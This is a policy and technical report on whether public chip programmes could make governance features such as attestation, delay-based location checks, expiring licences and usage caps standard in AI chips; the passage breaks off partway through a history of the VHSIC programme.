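# Can state-funded hardware consortia build governance features into AI chips?

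## Who decides what goes into an AI chip, and what a public chip programme can offer

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A governance feature is a function of the chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware) that lets someone other than the owner verify or limit how the chip is used. The main candidates are attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running; location verification, which checks roughly where a chip is; and usage limits, such as a licence that expires unless renewed. Much of the literature calls governance features "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

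Much of the interest in governance features comes from US export controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds an AI chip once it has gone abroad. The controls therefore apply to every buyer in a country, and smugglers still get round them. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A chip that could prove its location would make this harder. Other writers want to use the features to check whether countries keep to future agreements on AI.

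Chip companies have little commercial reason to develop the more restrictive of these features. One proposal is to develop the features through a public-private chip programme, in which a government and companies jointly fund or run chip research or development. A consortium is a programme of this kind in which rival companies share the work and help to govern it. The United States has tried programmes with and without a consortium for ordinary chips. In the VHSIC programme (1980 to 1990), the military paid companies to build chips to its specification. In Sematech (from 1987), rival manufacturers chose their shared research together. Whether such a programme could make a governance feature standard, meaning present and switched on in nearly all new AI chips, depends a good deal on who makes the decisions in the chip industry, and when.

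### From architecture to server

A chip starts as an architecture, a plan of which blocks it will have, how they exchange data, and which of them will hold its secret keys. Physical design turns the plan into an exact layout of transistors and wires. A factory, or foundry, then makes the chip from that layout. For Nvidia and Google, the foundry is mostly the Taiwanese company TSMC. Packaging joins several pieces of silicon into one product. *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a Broadcom design that puts four computing dies, one die for input and output, and six memory modules into a single package. The chip also needs firmware, and finally a server with boards, ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

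Different companies control different stages of this process. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture of the TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Nvidia designs its own chips but leaves much of the server work to others. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers from Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest. So adding a feature to the chip requires the chip designer's consent, while more firms could add one to the server.

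Where a feature sits also determines how late it can be added. The foundry permanently fixes the circuits, including the boot ROM, the memory that holds the first code a chip runs. Nobody can edit the boot ROM after manufacture, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, so a mistake in it lasts for the life of the chip. This complicates governance features, because most rely on a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and checks that first code.

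Firmware is easier to change than hardware, since an update can reach chips that customers already own. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests starting with a firmware update that gives exported chips an early form of operating licence, then hardening the hardware in later generations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which engineers could adapt to measure use. But Nvidia meant the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

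Another option is to put a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor can be far less powerful than the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding one to existing chips or servers would take one to three years, compared with two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time those chips need to fill the world's stock. However, a separate processor provides less protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for building the security processor into the main chip where possible, because signals that never leave the silicon are much harder for an attacker to alter.

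That stronger version would take years to introduce. *Technical Options* roughly estimates that getting a change into all leading designs would take one to four years. It adds 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure from Epoch AI, for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. CNAS puts the engineering alone at 18 months to four years, and Ansari uses the same range and adds four years for the chips to spread. These are judgements about work that no company has yet finished, and the most useful thing about them is probably that their wide ranges show how uncertain the timing is.

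If every new AI chip had a governance feature, chips without it would fairly quickly become a small share of total computing power. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. If that growth continues, chips without the feature would hold about 30% of the total one year after all new chips start to include it (1/3.3) and 9% after two (1/3.3²). But each year of delay before then would multiply the computing power of chips without the feature by 3.3. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives this growing stock as a main reason to hurry.

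Chip companies have their own reasons not to rush governance features. Each feature requires research, testing and sometimes extra parts. It has to work in the heat of a densely packed data centre, and for customers who disconnect their clusters from the internet for security. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Nvidia now renews its designs almost every year, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that tightening the security of one block of an AI chip can delay the whole chip or require changes to its supply chain. This is partly why the paper leans towards separate verification hardware.

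### How few companies design AI chips

About 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to a count by the analysts Jon Peddie Research cited in Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an August article on a Chinese business news site. So far, though, chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

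Estimates of Nvidia's share differ widely. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power, close to Epoch AI's figure of over 60%. Huxiu gives Nvidia about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. The gap most likely comes from what each figure counts. Google and Amazon long kept their chips for their own data centres, where they add to the world's computing power but don't count as sales. Both now also sell chips to outsiders, and quickly. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, double the quarter before.

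China is increasingly a separate market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese designers such as Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head now make more than half of domestic AI chip sales, though Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. No American programme would include these companies as members.

AI chips also have few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Two of the five are also among the leading chip designers.

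Because of this concentration, a government could cover most new chips outside China by reaching agreement with three or four companies, which is far easier than regulating 150. But a public research grant may not interest companies this large. Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, reports that Nvidia expects up to $428 billion in sales this year, most of it from data centres. One per cent of that is $4.3 billion. The concentration also may not last. Ansari warns that the dominance of a few manufacturers is ending, on about the same timescale as the research that the harder mechanisms need.

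### What a state can offer

A state can influence what companies put into chips in roughly six ways: research money, a specification, its own purchases, shared test facilities, its power to convene, and law. A public chip programme can combine the first five, while law works from outside the programme.

Economists usually justify public research funding on the ground that companies do too little research because others capture some of the gains. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, distinguish this from mission-oriented funding, where an agency pays for something it wants itself. Governance features mostly fall into the mission-oriented category. A company leaves out a usage limit because its customers don't want one, not because rivals might copy it. Research funding doesn't remove that objection, though it can make the feature cheaper or safer to include.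 The state also can't do much of the work outside the chip companies. CNAS expects the large majority of the research to take place inside the firms that build and sell AI chips, with outside laboratories contributing separable parts such as tamper-proof enclosures.

A specification describes what companies should build, and buyers or regulators can test products against it. The US standards agency NIST already publishes one for security processors, FIPS 140-3, with four increasing levels of protection. A specification isn't binding on its own, so governments tend to require it through a contract, a purchase or a rule.

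Purchases work best when the state is a large customer. Kuan and West describe the Pentagon as a buyer dominant enough in some markets to shape its suppliers, at the risk of locking in old technology. The Pentagon has no such position in AI chips. If five companies own 71% of the computing power, all other owners, including governments, share the remaining 29%. A defence ministry could still pay for a special version, but that would not change the ordinary product.

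Shared facilities have the most striking record. In the 1970s chip companies designed and manufactured their own products, and each company's design files worked only with its own production process. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, wanted designs that did not tie it to one vendor. It funded work at Caltech that separated design from manufacture, and from 1981 it funded MOSIS, a service that made working chips from designs by students, researchers and small companies. According to Kuan and West, independent foundries had appeared by the late 1980s, and many "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, followed. The division of labour between Google, Broadcom and TSMC grew out of that change.

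Convening means bringing rivals together to agree on something none of them would do alone. If a feature makes a chip slightly slower or less attractive, the first company to adopt it loses sales to those that wait. A joint commitment removes that disadvantage, but it doesn't give companies a reason to join if they would prefer that no chip had the feature.

The law can mandate a feature, barring companies from selling or exporting products without it, or it can reward companies for including it. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department promise access to foreign markets to companies that install a given set of security features. This reward would cost the Treasury nothing, but the state can offer it only because it has already restricted exports.

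### What counts as steering

Public programmes often claim credit for whatever their members later sell. To steer, in the sense used here, is to cause companies to sell products with a feature they would otherwise have left out, and to keep it after the public money ends. A programme has steered an industry if it passes four tests:

- The feature is in products on general sale, and not only in military versions or in demonstrators (working chips or boards built to prove a design).
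- The feature would have been absent without the programme.
- It is the feature the public side asked for, and not something the companies put in its place.
- It outlasts the funding.

A programme can be worth its money and still fail all of these tests. It may subsidise work that companies had already planned, or bring forward by two years a feature that customers would have demanded anyway. Suppose a government had paid Nvidia to add confidential computing, which shields a customer's data while the chip processes it. Nvidia built this into the H100 because customers wanted to protect their models and data, so the grant would at best have sped up the work. A grant could make more difference for a limit on how many chips an owner may link together, since few owners would ask for one.

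Some features serve both a company's own needs and outside oversight, which makes the evidence hard to judge. Attestation, for example, helps a cloud company check its own machines, as Google already does, and could also let an outside inspector check them. Companies will accept such features most readily, but they might have built them anyway, so the claim that a public programme steered the design is weakest for these features.

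MOSIS shows how hard the test of absence is to apply. The change reached the whole commercial industry, matched what DARPA wanted, and has lasted for forty years. Kuan and West argue that established companies had weak reasons to make it, or good reasons to resist, but nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1980s without MOSIS. The new arrangement also made money for newcomers, who then had good reason to keep it going. It's harder to say who would profit from a usage limit and so help to sustain it. DARPA also changed how companies make chips, which is different from adding a function that a chip's owner might want to remove.

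### The argument in seven premises

The case for using a public chip programme to spread governance features comes down to seven claims.

1. A definite feature exists that public research would improve. A programme can't specify something that nobody has defined, and it has little to add to something already finished.
2. Public money can change the chips that companies sell to everyone. Paying for a demonstrator is easy by comparison.
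3. A consortium will pursue an aim its members do not share. The members help to set the agenda, and they may prefer research that makes their chips faster or cheaper.
4. Companies will build in a feature that works, and they and their customers will leave it on. Plenty of functions ship in silicon and stay disabled.
5. Today's programmes have the means, in money, legal authority and access to the companies that matter.
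6. A programme adds something that law and sales terms do not. If an export rule or a vendor's contract can spread the same feature sooner, the programme needs some other justification, such as making the feature more secure.
7. Buyers and other governments will accept the result, rather than turning to chips without it.

An argument that depends on seven premises can easily fail even when each one looks plausible. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven hold would be about one in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). But they aren't independent. For instance, if customers like a feature, the third, fourth and seventh premises become more likely, while the claim that anybody needed steering becomes weaker.

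The proposal does not need the premise about consortia if a government contracts with individual companies. This may be simpler, because there are so few designers. But the proposal would then depend more on the premise that public money can change ordinary products, because a contractor could deliver exactly what the contract requires and still sell everyone else the chip it had planned.

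## How attestation, location checks and usage limits work

The first premise holds only for a feature that is well defined but unfinished, and the candidates differ a lot in both respects. Companies already sell chips with attestation, but nobody has settled how strict a cap on links between chips would have to be. Most of the other features depend on attestation, because a verifier has to know which chip sent a reply before trusting it.

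### Attestation, from factory to reply

Attestation uses digital signatures. Each chip has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't forge one. If the private key exists only inside one chip, a valid signature must have come from that chip.

Ansari describes the main parts of this in Nvidia's H100: a key fused into the chip, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and a report that a trusted part of an ordinary processor checks. In full, attestation usually has five steps:

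1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a unique private key and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the root of trust checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. It also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the code.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, which is a long random number (a nonce).
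4. The chip puts the nonce, its identity and the hashes into a report, and signs the report with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record, confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

The nonce stops an owner from recording a valid reply and resending it after the chip is gone, and the hashes stop them from running altered firmware on a genuine chip. Everything else depends on the private key staying inside the chip.

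Attestation of this kind covers the chip's identity and firmware but reveals little about what a customer is computing. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that nobody can yet verify the details of a job without seeing the customer's code or data, though the technology is getting closer. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, and Ansari reports, drawing on a 2025 paper, that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover jobs spread over several.

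### Security against the chip's owner

Companies developed attestation for customers who want it to work. A bank that rents GPUs can check that the machines are genuine, and the cloud company benefits from showing that they are. A governance feature has to work against the chip's owner, which is much harder. The owner may profit from defeating the feature, keeps the chip in its building for years, controls its power and network connection, and can buy spare chips to practise attacks on.

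Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's confidential computing, which supplies the attestation key, isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Researchers with such access have broken several kinds of trusted hardware already on sale. If an owner obtained a chip's key, any computer with a copy could answer challenges as if it were that chip, wherever the chip itself was.

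The protection a chip needs depends on who might try to cheat. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting to look mostly for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle prevent. Well-funded private groups could go further. A state could probably defeat individual chips in a specialist laboratory, but Ansari finds it implausible that even a state would do this thousands of times. States pose a bigger danger if they plant a flaw during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run.

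Ansari therefore argues that governance features needn't be tamper-proof, as long as they make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and private groups, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if a state tampers with its own chips. This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of tampering at nuclear sites.

Chip prices give a rough idea of how expensive a feature must be to defeat before it deters smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million (about $37,500 each), that smugglers sent to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Such a group would pay a few hundred dollars per chip to defeat a feature, but probably wouldn't bother if each chip needed a week in a specialist laboratory. Evidence of tampering helps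 much less against smuggling, since nobody will inspect a chip that has disappeared. It suits agreements between countries that admit inspectors.

### Location from the delay of a reply

Delay-based location verification is attestation with a timer. A trusted server at a known place, which the literature calls a landmark server, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since signals have a maximum speed, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

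distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, and the chip needs almost no time to compute it, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling there and back. If processing takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 km.

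Suppose the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in China. A smuggler who had moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China could not make them reply that quickly, even if the shell company's paperwork was convincing.

Congestion and indirect routes lengthen the delay, so a chip often looks further away than it is, even without tampering. An owner can also add delay on purpose, but this only widens the area where the chip might be, and AI Frontiers notes that the added delay is itself a warning sign. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) set out the scheme in its 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which describes it as harder to falsify than GPS but much less precise. GPS also works poorly inside data centres, according to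 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Making a chip look nearer is harder, but the formula doesn't rule it out. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner with unusually fast network connections could shorten the delay, and that an adversary who controlled a landmark server could falsify the measurement directly. A verifier can allow for fast connections by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no network can exceed. This raises the limit in the example from 1,000 to 1,500 km, still short of Hainan, but it also widens the area where a chip could be in every other case.

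With several servers, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a cloud GPU. The measured delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations around the world. Because the other two could not be ruled out, the method was better at disproving a claimed location than at finding the machine. Of the 169 probes that responded, one reported a delay too short for its registered position, most likely because that position was wrong. An official scheme would therefore have to verify the locations of its own servers.

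### What CSET found about accuracy and cost

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a report on location verification in October 2026. Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The CSET team compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates from network connections and delay-based checks. It found that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met its requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

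CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. The scenarios aren't independent observations, because they all share the same model structure, but the result evidently didn't depend on one particular guess about costs or smuggling rates. Feldgoise recommends inspections as a supplement, mainly to follow up on suspicious results.

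Inspectors can be fooled as well. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server company Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. A replica would have failed attestation because it has no key to sign with. But an inspector can notice things that a signed message leaves out, such as a mostly empty data centre.

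CSET estimates that delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Signals travel through fibre so fast that a timing error of only 0.32 milliseconds shifts the result by 32 km, so this accuracy requires nearby servers and a clean connection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a US bill to require location checks on exported chips, gives a looser figure of about 50 miles. Either accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

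Even with better accuracy, location doesn't show who is using a chip, which is the other main limit CSET identifies. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet would pass every check, since the chips are where they should be. The method also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, it works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network.

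A chip that stops replying is harder to interpret, because it may just have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to ordinary failures. The sudden loss of 2,400 chips would stand out, but a gradual loss might not, unless owners had to account for each broken chip.

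Estimates of the cost differ, though all are small for this industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. IAPS's summary estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The size of the network may explain much of the gap. Ansari reports that IAPS envisaged several dozen servers, while AI Frontiers says that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Spread across a million chips, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip per year.

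On chips that already support attestation, a location check requires only software or firmware. Engineers have run a basic version on the H100. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but the attestation it relies on works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. In April 2026, Ansari still rated software-based location checks as near-term, one step below deployable.

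Whether software and firmware checks are good enough depends on the adversary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that they are easier to fool than tamper-proof silicon, which would need considerable further research. It argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. This seems right if each location has to be falsified separately. If one firmware flaw let an owner falsify them all, evading the checks would be no harder for a large project than for a small one.

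### Recognising a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose a method that uses no key, so there is no key to steal. It relies on the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter, and a program records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a random number that determines which parts compete and how long they wait. Each random number produces a different fingerprint, so an old answer is useless.

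They tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200s, running each of two challenges ten times on every chip. For each chip and challenge, eight runs served as the reference and two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When the program used the better match of two runs, it was right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This is a promising result from a small sample. The fingerprint also takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, which is a drawback because the method estimates distance from delays of milliseconds. If an owner made the computation 1% faster than the verifier expected, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide about 2,900 km, enough to move a chip from Kuala Lumpur to China. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of risk. They also call for tests on many more chips, across temperatures and over a chip's lifetime, and for evidence that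 nobody can simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint. They add that inside knowledge of how the GPUs work would help greatly. Only the chip companies have that knowledge, so a public programme would need their cooperation.

### Licences that expire

A usage limit goes further than a location check because the chip itself restricts what the owner can do. In offline licensing, a chip needs a signed licence that expires after a certain time or amount of use. The owner can fetch the licence by any route, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the issuer. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A related commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, lets customers pay to unlock functions in processors they already have.

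*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a firmware licence, which Petrie had proposed earlier, as the fastest version to introduce. But a skilled attacker might have to defeat only one mechanism. The newer design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block works independently and controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right.

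When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce, which the owner passes to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits, so the chip holds no private key to steal. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops performing its function, which makes the chip's results useless. This requires no "off" signal, so the limit works even if a stolen chip is kept in a shielded room with no connection.

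The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The scheme fails if a nonce repeats, since an owner could then use an old licence again. Petrie's calculation of this risk contains a slip. It assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years:

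10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

The paper gives 36 × 10¹², which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. With 3.65 × 10¹² licences over the five years, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 3.65 × 10¹² / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶, not 10⁻²⁵ as printed. The chance of any repeat among all the licences is about n²/2N, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, where n is the number of licences and N the number of possible nonces.

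This error makes no practical difference, but a poor random number generator would matter because it could repeat a number far sooner than calculated. Petrie admits that random number generators are hard to verify and sketches an alternative that counts licences in permanent memory.

Under the same assumptions, the authority would have to issue 2 billion licences a day for a million chips, or about 23,000 a second, and ten times as many with 10,000 blocks per chip. An outage could stop legitimate work, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency routes for delivering them. Losing every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips, and a thief who obtained the keys could unlock them, so deciding who holds the keys is important and politically difficult.

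Petrie mainly argues that redundancy favours the defender. Someone who wants to unlock a chip would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and do so on more than 10,000 chips to matter. This argument works only if the blocks fail independently, because anyone who finds a design error common to all of them can defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including one without cryptography. In that version, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After about 100 licences, half the secret could be exposed, and Petrie estimates that guessing a valid licence would then take around 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second. This is much less secure than the main design, but acceptable for a backup.

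Ansari doubts the size estimate. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against determined attackers takes extra area, power and design effort, and 40,000 transistors per block seems barely enough to include it. The blocks are also spread across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still use 2.5% of the transistors in an H100, so the objection may be more about design effort than space. But nobody has built a chip with these blocks, and Ansari says hardware off-switches need research and development.

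### Meters and caps on links

Metering means counting the operations a chip performs. Petrie's blocks already do this in a simple way, since their allowance falls with use. A separate meter could report the total to an outside party or stop the chip at a limit. The H100's existing counters would make a cheap meter if the owner cooperates, but a meter that must work even when the owner tries to defeat it needs new, protected circuits.

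The engineering of a usage meter is fairly well defined, but it's less clear what its count should represent. A rule about training runs needs the total number of operations for a whole run, but a meter measures only one chip. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could present the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. A useful meter would therefore also have to record which chips worked together, without counting the same operation twice. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, so Ansari expects any fixed threshold to need constant revision.

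A cap on links between chips is meant to prevent large training runs directly. In one version, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, chips exchange data at full speed within an approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it. The owner could use each group normally, but training one model across many groups would be slow.

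Training methods that need less communication would make the cap less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 20 gigabytes, which a capped link would carry in 20 seconds, less than 1% of the interval. With a trillion parameters, the same transfer would take about 2,000 seconds, or most of the 38 minutes, unless the owner could divide the data among many links. The cap might therefore still slow the training of the largest models, but the size of the effect depends on training methods, which change every year.

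Ansari rates usage caps built into chips as speculative and finds no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop the most advanced training while still allowing ordinary scientific computing. Engineers could probably build a cap if the limit were specified.

### FlexHEG, a general-purpose version

Each feature described so far has a fixed function, but the rules that governments want may change faster than chips do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG that could support many rules. FlexHEG puts an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor can monitor, encrypt and sign the data that leaves the AI chip. Its firmware could check compliance with a rule, such as a limit on the computation used for training, and either report the result or enforce the rule.

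In the reporting version, which is less restrictive, the guarantee processor would produce a signed certificate that the owner had met some condition. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the owner could decide whether to show it to anyone. The certificate could let a company prove how much computation it had used without revealing its model or data. For rules that depend on time, the processor also needs a reliable clock.

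If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs certificates. A stricter option also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. The designers keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which would be an obvious worry for a buyer. Under the stricter option, a false alarm would still destroy an expensive chip.

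FlexHEG can concentrate its protection in one place, unlike Petrie's scattered blocks, and Ansari considers this easier to harden. But an attacker who gets past the enclosure has defeated all of the protection. The guarantee processor also sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip. The designers recommend using open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which outsiders can examine, for the processor's root of trust. Ansari suggests using existing counters in the near term, where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors later for international agreements.

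### How ready the features are, and what research is missing

| Feature | What it needs | State in late 2026 | Main research gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Root of trust in the silicon, plus firmware | On sale, but not built to resist a hostile owner with physical access | Keys that stay secret in the owner's hands |
| Delay-based location | Software or firmware on chips with attestation, plus landmark servers | In early use | Protected keys, and resistance to false delays |
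| Expiring licence in firmware | Firmware on chips with suitable security hardware | Proposed | Protection of the single licence check |
| Expiring licence in embedded blocks | New silicon | Design on paper | A working chip, and a realistic size for protected blocks |
| Metering | Firmware for existing counters, new silicon for protected ones | Counters exist; a secure meter doesn't | Protected counters, and reliable totals across many chips |
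| Caps on links | New silicon for caps inside the chip | Speculative, according to Ansari | A limit that stops large training runs and little else |
| FlexHEG | Extra processor and enclosure, ideally built into later chips | Early design | A proven enclosure, and the cost in speed |

Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms finds that those that are ready mostly help with monitoring or administration, while those a treaty would need most, such as secure meters and hardware off-switches, are the least developed. Many policy proposals describe both kinds as if they were equally available. The flexHEG proposal is more optimistic than Ansari about what can eventually be built, and expresses confidence that some version is feasible. But it also says that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that reaching high physical standards could take several years. The two therefore differ mostly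 on how soon the mechanisms will be ready and how much to promise in the meantime.

Tamper resistance is probably the best target for a public programme. Protected keys and circuits would make attestation, location checks, licences and meters all harder to defeat, and chip companies have little reason of their own to pay for them. Caps on links and basic location checks leave the least for research to improve, because the caps lack a definition and companies can largely finish the checks by themselves.

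A programme could specify tamper resistance in terms that a laboratory can test. *Technical Options* suggests certifying the guarantee processor much as other security processors are certified under FIPS 140-3. The test would also have to cover the enclosure, which must let out the heat of an AI chip, carry its very fast data connections, and survive years of vibration and maintenance without a false alarm. The enclosure must also resist attack by teams with months to study it and many samples to work on. Nobody has yet shown an enclosure that does all of this.

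## How VHSIC paid companies to build chips to a military specification

The second premise is that public money can change the chips companies sell to everyone, which goes further than paying for an enclosure that works in a laboratory. The Pentagon tried something like this with its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme. It set the targets and companies competed for the contracts, so the programme is a fairly direct test of what a state can achieve with money and a specification.

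### Why the Pentagon wanted its own chips

In the 1960s the US military was the chip industry's largest customer. By 1978 commercial buyers accounted for more than 90% of sales, and manufacturers had become less interested in military orders, which were small and scattered. *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report on the programme, estimates that by 1980 the chips in many weapons were ten or more years behind those in commercial products. The gap was growing, and there were signs that Soviet weapons had begun to use sophisticated chips.

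Most commercial chips could not withstand the temperatures and radiation that military equipment had to survive, so the Pentagon decided to pay for chips that were tough enough for weapons and as advanced as the best commercial ones.

### Two generations of chips

The programme set targets for two generations. Chips of the first would have a feature size of 1.25 microns and run at 25 megahertz, and chips of the second would reach 0.5 microns and 100 megahertz. (Feature size is the width of the smallest details on a chip, and a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.) A further target combined speed with density. It multiplied the clock speed by the number of logic gates, the small circuits that each perform one logical operation, on a square centimetre of chip. The targets were 5 × 10¹¹ and 10¹³, which at the required speeds means:

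first generation: 5 × 10¹¹ / (25 × 10⁶) = 20,000 gates per cm²

second generation: 10¹³ / (100 × 10⁶) = 100,000 gates per cm²

Each square centimetre of a second-generation chip would therefore do 20 times as much work, because the clock would run four times as fast and the gates would be packed five times as densely.

| Phase | Start | Contractors | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1980 | Nine companies | Plan the work |
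| 1 | May 1981 | Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW, Westinghouse | Build 1.25-micron chips and demonstrate them on test boards |
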